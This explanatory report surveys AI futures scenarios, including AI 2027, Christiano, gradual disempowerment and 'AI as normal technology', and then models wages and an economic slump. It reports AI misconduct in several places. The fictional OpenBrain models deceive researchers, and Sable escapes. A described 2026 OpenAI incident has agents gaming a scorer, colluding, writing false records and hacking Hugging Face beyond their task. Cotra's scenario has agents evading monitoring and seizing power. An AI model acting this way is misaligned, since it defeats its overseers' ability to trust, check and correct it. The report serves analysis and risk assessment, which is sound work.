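The best-known expert scenario, AI 2027, is a single story told a few months at a time, with no matrix. It appeared online in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more readable.

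The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would follow, and continued this way until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They supported the story with separate forecasts, including ones of when AI would reach certain abilities, how quickly progress would then accelerate, and what goals the systems might have. More than 100 people commented on drafts.

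Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they aimed for predictive accuracy, so *AI 2027* is partly a forecast under the definitions used here, though a less confident one than it may seem. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it 60% likely that AGI will come later. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

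The scenario follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. In early 2026 these systems make its progress on algorithms 50% faster, so it achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. The writers estimate that algorithms account for about half of all AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so overall progress is only about a quarter faster at this point. By January 2027, a model called Agent-2 has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, and the speedup continues to grow.

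A high multiplier also brings research to its limits sooner. In the writers' example, human researchers halve the cost of training a given model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. If only five to ten more halvings are possible, the cost would stop falling after about 18 to 37 days.

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026 its government starts to merge the country's AI companies into one project and plans to steal OpenBrain's best model. By the end of that year, software jobs are in turmoil and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. During 2027 OpenBrain's systems overtake people at every task. They also become misaligned, lie about research that could expose them, and design their successors to serve them rather than humans.

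When OpenBrain's researchers discover the deception, there is a public outcry. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) summarises the choice that follows, which leads to one of two endings. The decision-makers can slow down, or they can race on because the evidence of misalignment is speculative and China is only months behind.

In the race ending, OpenBrain continues, and the American government gives the company's AI systems an ever larger role in the economy and the armed forces. Once robots can keep industry going without people, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. As in Tegmark's *Conquerors*, there is no war. In the slowdown ending, the company brings in outside researchers, returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys. People survive and become rich, but a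 small committee of officials and company leaders controls the most powerful system in the world.

The writers reached the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They added the second ending because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The endings' shared past is a strength of the design because it lets readers see which decision the writers think matters most.

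The method's main weakness is that a single path hides the alternatives at each step. The Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes two kinds of bottleneck that sceptics expect. A shortage of something such as computing power could slow AI research, and slow factory construction or regulation could delay the use of AI in the economy. Someone who takes both seriously would expect much slower progress, but *AI 2027* has no ending in which that happens. Its writers partly made up for this by offering prizes for rival scenarios. A long chain of specific events is also less probable than it feels, and the story's dates can now be compared with what happened.

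Writing such a story can be useful to the writer even if nobody else learns much from it. The LessWrong user romeo (2025) wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario, on three Sundays and admitted that its endings were weak. By the time he posted it, he had already changed some of his views because writing it had made him look up details.

### Acting the future out

When one team writes a story, it decides what every side does, and its characters tend to do whatever suits the plot. Tabletop exercises address this by giving each side to a different person. One player might be the head of an AI company, another the American president and a third the Chinese leader. A facilitator describes the situation, the players choose their actions, and the facilitator works out the combined result. The next round begins a few months later in the story.

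In the office example, the player running the government might ban firms from dismissing clerks because of AI. The player running the largest bank responds by moving its offices abroad. The government did not expect this and drops the ban. A single author could have thought of this sequence, but would have had less reason to.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues drew on such exercises for *AI 2027*. They give the number as about 25 in the scenario's introduction and as "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants, on their page about the project. Computing researchers use role play on a smaller scale. Barnett and colleagues describe one study in which journalists played a game in the style of *Dungeons & Dragons* to explore how they might use software that detects faked videos. In another, a role-playing game helped software developers find security threats.

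Games are good at showing how people react to one another, but weak on everything the facilitator has to decide. If the facilitator rules that a new model can break into a rival's computers, the game proceeds as if it can, even if an engineer would disagree. The players also risk nothing, so someone playing a president may start a confrontation that a real president would avoid. Each session gives only one outcome, so a pattern means little until it has appeared in many sessions with different players.

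### Working backwards

The Government Office for Science recommends that governments use its scenarios alongside backcasting, which starts from a desired future and works out how to reach it. This makes sense because none of those scenarios describes a future that most people would choose.

Suppose the clerks' trade union wants office staff to work half the hours for the same pay by 2040. Its planners ask what must already be true for that to happen, and then ask the same about each answer:

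- **2040:** Office staff work 18 hours a week on full pay.
- **2037:** The law sets a shorter working week, and a public fund makes up the lost wages.
- **2033:** The fund has a reliable income, perhaps from shares in the companies that run the AI systems.
- **2029:** Parliament has voted to create the fund, while the companies still need the government's permission to expand.

The last line is the most useful because it shows that the union's best chance may come years before most clerks notice any change. But backcasting encourages planners to forget that their opponents also have plans. The list doesn't explain why the companies would give up the shares, or what happens if they move to a country that doesn't require this.

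It also matters who chooses the future to work back from. In 12 of the 59 papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, the scenarios were mainly meant to let marginalised groups imagine technology for themselves. In one project, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities and discussed the technology they would want there. But participants had real control over the process and its outcome in only five papers. In 21, the researchers merely consulted people, for example by asking them to rank options or comment on finished scenarios, and in three they involved nobody but themselves.

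The review covers research papers in English from one digital library, so its percentages don't describe government or think-tank scenarios, though these are hardly more open to public input. The British office commissioned a small study of public opinion for its 2023 set, but the participants responded to five scenarios that experts had already chosen. CFG consulted only experts and excluded anyone with a direct link to the AI industry.

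The same experts also contribute to different sets of scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's 20 advisers, and CFG used the *AI 2027* estimates of future computing power to set upper limits for its own. So if two sets of scenarios both predict that AI will soon automate AI research, they may reflect the same experts' opinion.

### Letting software list the possibilities

Workshops examine only a few futures because people tire. Abdelwahed and colleagues, three computer scientists at Scottish universities, therefore wrote Polyscene, a program that searches for every future their model allows. An analyst specifies the facts that can change, the events that can change them, the conditions each event requires, and the starting situation. The program tries every permitted sequence of events up to a set length and returns one scenario for each different outcome it can reach on the chosen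 drivers.

Their simplest example is a version of Shell's problem in 1972, with two drivers: whether the oil producers act together, and whether the Middle East is at peace. The model has five possible events, including the outbreak of a war, an embargo and a split among the producers. In one sequence, war breaks out, America sends supplies to an ally, and an embargo follows. In another, the producers split, peace holds and the economy grows. The analyst can also rule out contradictions throughout the story. An embargo requires the producers to act together, so no permitted sequence can have a split and an embargo in force at the same time.

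For a larger test, the researchers modelled relations between six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. With at most five events per story, the program found eight outcomes, in which five of the pairs went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, all between pairs from those five.

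Five pairs chosen at random would include all three wars about 2% of the time, so this was probably not luck. But it is weak evidence that the program can anticipate wars, because the researchers built the model after the wars had happened, and anyone who follows the news could have named some of the most hostile pairs in 2021. In a second test, on shipping, the program's output included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

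As that omission suggests, the method's main limit is that no scenario can include an event the analyst left out of the model, however thorough the program is within it. Analysts know most of the relevant events for wars and shipping routes from history, but not for AI, which the researchers' case studies don't include. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can also write scenarios, but Abdelwahed and colleagues note that these often contradict themselves even though they read smoothly.

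### From scenarios to decisions

Scenarios become useful mainly when someone tests a decision against them. In what the Government Office for Science calls stress-testing, officials ask how a policy would perform in each scenario and change it where it fails. The office reports that departments across the British government have used its 2023 scenarios this way. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote up in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

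*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest advice on how to decide. The researchers work at RAND, where Kahn began. They supplied the outline, and language models drafted most of the text. The researchers then checked the facts and corrected the drafts, which sometimes cited papers that didn't exist. The paper synthesizes other people's work, so the strength of its recommendations depends on the arguments for them.

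Their central recommendation is to ask how to prepare for several possible futures instead of asking when AGI will arrive. Military planners already do this. They prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be terrible, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Sarma and colleagues partly accept the familiar argument that governments should always prepare for the fastest scenario because being caught unprepared would do more harm than acting too early. But they point out that early action has downsides that are harder to see. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from small ones, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Taken to its limit, the argument would justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

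Regret makes this comparison explicit. In decision theory, the regret of a choice is the difference between its benefit and the benefit of the best choice in the same scenario. The invented figures below show the benefit to a government, in arbitrary units, of preparing early for AI or waiting.

| | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare early: benefit | 4 | 6 | 7 | |
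| Wait: benefit | 8 | 5 | 0 | |
| Prepare early: regret | 4 | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| Wait: regret | 0 | 1 | 7 | **7** |

If progress is slow, waiting scores 8 and preparing scores 4, so a government that prepared has a regret of 4. If progress is fast, waiting scores 0 and preparing scores 7, so a government that waited has a regret of 7. A government that wants to keep its worst regret small should therefore prepare.

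This calculation uses no probabilities, which is both its attraction and its weakness. Suppose the government gives slow progress a 70% chance, steady progress 20% and fast progress 10%. Waiting then averages 6.6 and preparing only 4.7, yet the calculation still recommends preparing. The recommendation also depends on which scenarios are included. Without the fast one, the largest regrets are 4 for preparing and 1 for waiting, so the calculation recommends waiting instead. Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore determine the recommendation before anyone discusses policy.

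The table also shows why it helps to look for more options. Suppose the government could put off its larger decisions and hire people who know how to test AI systems, with payoffs of 7, 6 and 5. The regrets would be 1, 0 and 2, so the largest would be smaller than that of either original choice. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments like this that are worth having in every scenario: technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, and ways to track their progress. They contrast these with policies that make sense only on one timetable, such as strict safety rules designed for AGI within a few years.

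A government that puts off a decision needs to know when to return to it. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or AI doing more than half of AI research. They advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and crossed other thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, but none of them alone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Under the triggers they propose, officials would have to re-examine their assumptions but could reach any conclusion, with the risk that they still do nothing.

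Different policies also need different evidence. A model that can help someone design a dangerous virus is a threat as soon as it exists, so security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, before any company sells it. Support for research and training takes years to produce results and should continue whatever the latest forecast says. Governments can wait for signs in the economy, such as falling wages or job losses, before helping workers, but only if the means to help are already in place. In the office example, the government could wait for the hiring figures before it pays for retraining, but it would have to pass the law, find the money and set up the courses years earlier.

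## How do people lose or keep control in these scenarios?

A government that waits for evidence before acting assumes it will still be able to act when the evidence arrives. Writers on AI control disagree about whether that assumption is right. Four accounts cover most of their views: a sudden takeover, a build-up of failures, a slow loss of human influence, and a future in which people stay in control. Each account is an argument, so anyone who rejects its conclusion should be able to say which premise is wrong.

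### Sudden takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the best-known case for a sudden takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has four premises:

1. Training gives an AI system goals that its developers did not choose and can't reliably inspect.
2. AI systems that improve themselves will become far more capable than people.
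3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computers, energy and raw materials.
4. A system that doesn't care about people has no reason to leave them what they need to live.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. They illustrate this with a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that trained it, secretly gathers resources and releases an engineered disease.

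The conclusion depends most on how much power a large lead in intelligence brings. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026), a professor writing from Sydney objects that intelligence and power are different things. An AI trying to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission, and would then face lawsuits, public anger and activists blocking bulldozers. The reply is that these obstacles mostly stop people who announce their plans. Fraudsters hide theirs, and a capable AI could likewise hide its purpose and work through companies that already have permits and expect to make money. The disagreement is therefore about how far an AI could get before anyone understood what it was doing.

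Defenders of the argument often compare it to chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But this confidence comes from a long record of grandmasters beating beginners, in games where both sides start with the same pieces. There is no such record for AI against humanity, and humanity starts with nearly all the resources.

### How could software kill everyone?

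The missing steps in these scenarios became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of this within ten years above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that Coxon conceded that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". CNN asked researchers on both sides for specifics, and Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reproduces the CNN article.

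The first suggestion was disease. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said a much more capable AI could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Soares thought the AI might run an automated laboratory itself. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that someone would still have to turn the design into a virus. He compared this to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. He added that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, but such weapons are rare because laws, police and controls on supplies work.

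Xing's point about controls is stronger than the one about the difficulty of laboratory work, because controls apply however clever the designer is. CNA reports that Stanford researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses and had a commercial laboratory make them by mail order. Those viruses infect bacteria and are very far from a disease that could kill everyone, but the case shows that a designer doesn't need their own laboratory or laboratory skills.

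Soares also worried about robots that can build factories, power stations and more robots. He argued that once such robots exist, people could pass a point of no return without noticing, after which the machines would no longer need them. CNN countered that Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling Tesla's humanoid robots. Those delays are a good reason to doubt that this will happen soon, but not to doubt that it could happen.

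On nuclear weapons, Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, said that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. She noted that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to arrive on a USB drive. The lack of a connection made that attack harder, which supports her argument. But a person carried the drive in, and Larsen's scenario also relies on people who can be tricked into helping.

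Researchers at RAND studied more systematically whether an AI could kill every human, but not whether it would try, as one of them explains in Scientific American. They examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate, and found extinction very hard to cause but not impossible. According to the Los Angeles Times, they thought existing safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if governments bring AI into the chain of decisions.

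Soares thinks such studies prove little by ruling out the known methods, because he fears an AI that could "start from almost nothing" and invent better weapons than ours. Xing calls this handwaving, which he says is fine in a debate, but lawmakers need a chain of physical evidence. Khlaaf objects that it must be possible to prove a scientific claim wrong. In the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers, says predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test.

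Soares is right that a method can exist before anyone can describe it. Nobody in 1800 could have explained how one bomb might destroy a city. But the same reasoning would support almost any claim about a sufficiently powerful being, so it can't show how likely the outcome is. A better response to Khlaaf is to test the premises separately. Researchers can check whether AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them, hide what they are doing, or can get people to carry out physical tasks for them.

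The dispute also covers only part of what people mean by "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the word to mean human extinction, but others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. An AI that ran the army, the banks and the power stations but let everyone live would still have taken over, and doubts about plagues and stolen missiles do little to rule out that kind of takeover.

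### Failure by accumulation

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told National Geographic that AI's abilities are developing so unevenly that there might never be a point at which it becomes AGI. People could likewise lose control of AI without any single event that marks the loss.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Its main argument runs as follows:

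1. Developers can train AI systems to achieve what people can measure much more easily than what people actually want.
2. Companies and governments that hand decisions to such systems get better measured results, so their competitors do the same.
3. As the systems improve, they find more ways to raise the measurements without delivering what people wanted.
4. People gradually lose the ability to notice the difference or to correct it.

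The conclusion is that human intentions have less and less effect on what happens, even though each step looks like progress at the time. Suppose the insurer in the office example replaces its clerks with a system rewarded for reducing complaints. The system could settle claims more fairly, or it could make complaining so tiresome that customers give up. The company's figures would show fewer complaints in both cases.

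Christiano added a more violent possibility, in which training produces systems that seek influence because it helps them score well on many tasks. These systems would behave well while people could still correct them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack could cause many automated systems to fail together, after people had become too dependent on them to recover.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 account, as summarised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), covers a wider range of harms. In it, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited damage, but together they weaken institutions until society collapses.

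Both versions assume that damage builds up faster than people repair it. That assumption is open to question, because customers complain to newspapers, regulators investigate, and a company that discovers its figures are misleading can choose better ones. But each of these corrections depends on somebody outside the system finding out what is happening. If the regulator and the newspaper rely on similar AI systems to read the insurer's files, they may miss the same problem. The account is therefore most convincing where people cannot check results independently, and weakest where failures are obvious, such as a bridge collapse.

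### Gradual disempowerment

In Christiano's account, AI systems do something other than what people wanted. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argued in 2025 that people could lose control even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Their argument, which they call gradual disempowerment, goes roughly like this:

1. Companies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
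2. AI will become better or cheaper than people in these roles.
3. An organisation that keeps people in them will lose to competitors that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will drift away from serving them, and people will have little power left to pull them back.

Jedlička describes how this would happen in each area of life. In the economy, AI replaces workers first and then the people who make business decisions. In culture, AI produces a growing share of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. The state becomes efficient but offers citizens no real way to take part. The government in the office example has already begun to change in this way, because it used to depend on income tax from thousands of clerks and now depends on a handful of companies.

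The weakest premise is that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. Most countries look after people who are too old or ill to work, and they don't do this only for the tax revenue. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that those people live among voters and workers who expect to need the same help one day. No country has ever had nearly everyone depend on such help, so it is unknown whether the help would continue.

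### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual accounts go wrong earlier, because in them technology changes for decades while society's attitudes stay roughly as they are now. He points out that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Nobody in their scenarios sees what is happening, becomes angry and organises against it.

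He lists several ways in which people could change the course of events:

- **Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and if workers blame AI for layoffs, it may not matter politically whether they are right.
- **Organised resistance.** English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, and may organise better than the Luddites did.
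- **Different institutions.** The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI in different ways, so the whole world is unlikely to go through the same decline together.
- **Attachment and resentment.** Some people will grow fond of AI companions and defend them. Others will rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom.

Jedlička therefore expects the future to branch, possibly into open conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". The upheaval could come before the technology does, just because people expect it to arrive. He thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality than the gradual scenarios in that it includes rivalry and confrontation between countries.

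This criticism seriously weakens the claim that decline would be smooth and worldwide, but it does less to weaken the claim that people could lose control. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he accepts that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before any revolt. He also reports Kulveit's reply that security forces equipped with AI could keep a revolution in check. Strikes also become much weaker once employers can manage without the strikers. The screenwriters had power in 2023 because the studios could not make new shows without them.

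Each side may be right about a different period. Resistance is most likely to work while institutions still need people, but the harm at that stage may be too small to make many people resist. Conflict could also weaken human control, since a government facing riots might hand more policing to machines.

### Continued control and slow adoption

The fourth account predicts no loss of control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject both utopian and dystopian visions that treat it like a separate species. "Normal" is a misleading word for this, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had to explain that they don't mean mundane or predictable. Their argument is roughly this:

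1. Inventing a capable AI system, turning it into useful products, and changing how organisations work are separate steps, and the last of them usually takes decades.
2. An AI system's power depends on what people allow it to do, as well as on how capable it is.
3. People can limit and monitor systems, and shut them down, without first solving the problem of alignment.

They conclude that people can stay in control through familiar means such as security engineering, audits and law, and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI.

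This depends on safeguards spreading at least as fast as the systems that need them. The most serious objection is that an AI company can use a new system on the first day, before outsiders have had a chance to examine it, while a hospital or an insurer may take years to adopt it. Control failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

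Kapoor and Narayanan answer this in a later essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They argue that known methods would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions, but they do not claim the general problem is solved. As agents become more capable, they write, people will be able to control them only if companies and governments invest in better methods, turn these into usable tools and make sure companies adopt them. They also want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. Their optimism therefore depends on companies changing how they behave, which slow adoption elsewhere in the economy does not ensure.

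### What happened at Hugging Face

The fullest public account of the agents' behaviour comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an internal test in which OpenAI gave agents cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve because of a mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

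The investigators inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, which is evidence of what steered their behaviour but not of feelings. On this evidence, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they found a way to produce the right answer to any of the problems without solving it. But they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they began a large joint effort to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

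The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. But about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries. All the false entries they noticed were small tests meant to help fool the scorer, although people would read the same records.

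The investigators mostly covered one week, and did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training had produced their behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

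Commentators drew very different conclusions. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, saw almost exactly what people worried about AI had predicted. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for writing about a "civilization" of agents that "sacrificed" themselves, because such language draws attention away from OpenAI, which had seen warning signs months earlier. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, denied that the agents had really cheated or hacked, since OpenAI had not restricted them properly. That is hard to accept, because hacking is still hacking when poor restrictions make it possible. But Olson's complaint about language is fair, and the case is worrying even when described without such terms.

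### Which accounts does the incident support?

The incident quite strongly supports one premise of the sudden-takeover argument, that training can produce systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, even when the systems' own reasoning identifies the behaviour as wrong. It also shows that many agents can cooperate on a difficult project that nobody assigned to them. It offers no evidence that AI could defeat humanity or build anything in the physical world. The agents were only trying to pass a test, and activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended.

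In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. She thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within another six months. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company hands over more of its work to them. By the time governments and armies depend on these systems, the agents might be able to seize power. For the secret break-in to lead to a seizure of power, her scenario needs the slow growth of dependence that the gradual accounts describe.

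Cotra stresses that this is her personal view, and there is no way to measure half of a takeover. The remaining steps may be much harder than the ones the agents have completed. A reader of her post listed possible ways to complete a takeover, from a robot coup to nuclear threats, and thought most of them would not be feasible in the next six months. Still, outside investigators could look for a hidden presence inside a company, which makes it a much more testable prediction than extinction.

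Narayanan and Kapoor consider the evidence mixed. If ordinary precautions would have stopped the attack, capable AI is not yet beyond human control. But OpenAI had more expertise than almost any other organisation and still did not take those precautions. OpenAI also disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*.

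Christiano's account fits the OpenAI case best. OpenAI wanted to know how good its agents were at finding security flaws, but it could only measure their scores, and the agents worked to raise those scores. Events from one week at one company can't show whether the same thing would happen to courts, banks or governments, or whether those institutions would fail to correct it.

The attack itself has almost no bearing on gradual disempowerment, because no institution stopped needing people. The investigation is more relevant. Three experts who wanted to judge the evidence for themselves had to hand most of the reading to one of the models they were investigating, because three people could not have done it in the time they had.

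## What happens to work and income in these scenarios?

Whether institutions keep needing people depends largely on whether anyone will still pay people to work. The abundance story and the slump stories both start with AI that does most work cheaply. They make different assumptions about whether some tasks will remain that only people can do, whether anyone will buy the extra output, and whether people who lose their wages will get an income from somewhere else.

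### Twice the output, less pay

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares. Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods and services and has a labour share of 60%, so workers receive 60 and owners 40. If AI then doubles output to 200 but the labour share falls to 20%, workers receive 40, a third less than before.

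The owners' income has meanwhile risen from 40 to 160. A 12.5% tax on it would raise 20, enough to bring the workers back to 60, and still leave the owners with three and a half times their original income. Restoring the workers' old share of the larger total would take 80, or half of all capital income.

With output at 200, workers earn more in total than before as long as their share stays above 30%. If output grew fivefold, the threshold would be 12%. These totals don't show how wages are divided among workers. A fall in total wages from 60 to 40 could mean that every worker earns a third less, or that a third of them earn nothing. Workers' incomes also depend on how much capital they own, for example through pensions.

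### When wages rise and when they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024), models what could make wages fall. It divides all work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. The tasks differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. At any moment, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount, and people have to do the rest. As computers improve, that amount rises.

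The tasks also depend on one another. Filling in insurance claim forms faster is little use if nobody checks them. Automation therefore pushes wages both up and down. Once form-filling is automated, checkers become more valuable because they have more claims to check, but the people who used to fill in forms now compete for checking jobs.

The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to an invented economy with four units of capital per worker, where one unit can do as much of an automated task as one worker. It uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in their main simulations, so doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another.

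| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

As machines become able to do more of the tasks, output never falls, but wages more than double and then drop back to where they began. Once machines can do 80% of the tasks, people are no longer scarce, because four units of capital spread over those tasks give the same amount per task as one worker spread over the other 20%. Beyond that point, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and they earn only what it would cost to have a machine do it.

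More capital delays the fall in wages. With 16 units of capital per worker instead of four, the wage at 80% automation is about 6.3 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the building of machines, factories and power plants. If some tasks always remain for people, faster automation can make wages grow faster. In their simulations, long-run wage growth is highest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and it stops at about 18%. But once machines can do every task, wages drop to the value of a machine's work, however much capital there is.

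They simulate four scenarios, each starting with a labour share of 66%. They define AGI as AI that can do everything people can, which is stricter than the definition used so far.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, and some always remain | Output and wages both grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | Wages rise a little, then collapse before the 20 years are up; growth settles at 18% a year |
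| Aggressive AGI | Everything after five years | Wages collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | A large part of all tasks very soon, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital |

The outcome depends most on whether human tasks have an upper limit of complexity. Korinek and Suh think they do because the brain's computing capacity is finite. Even if machines could do every task, a society might not let them be priests, judges or lawmakers, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. Scarce land or minerals would work against wage growth. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource that nobody can produce more of and that earns 10% of national income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

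The model leaves out inequality between households and economic slumps, both of which matter for the public debate. It assumes that a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital, so that household keeps getting richer even when wages collapse. It also assumes that everything the economy produces is sold, so there can be no slump.

### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 an investment research firm published a scenario about exactly such a slump. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", takes the form of a memo from June 2028 that looks back on two years of decline. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The events run as follows:

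1. In late 2025 AI gets so good at programming that large customers threaten to write their own software. Software companies cut their prices, dismiss staff and spend the savings on AI.
2. Other companies with many office workers do the same. Profits and share prices rise until October 2026.
3. AI agents begin to shop for people and look for the best price every time. This hurts businesses that live off habit, such as delivery apps and insurers, and card companies that charge shops 2–3%.
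4. Dismissed professionals take worse jobs, which pushes down wages there too. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber and earns $45,000.
5. Consumer spending falls sharply, because the best-paid 10% of earners account for more than half of it. Companies protect their profits by replacing more people.
6. Software companies default on their loans, many of which life insurers hold. Lenders start to worry about $13 trillion of mortgages, because even their safest borrowers may lose their salaries.

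In one scenario, unemployment is 10.2% by June 2028, and the S&P 500 index of American shares is 38% below its peak. The labour share has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%. Federal tax receipts are 12% below projections just as more people need help. Politicians are arguing about whether to tax AI computing or give the public a claim on AI profits.

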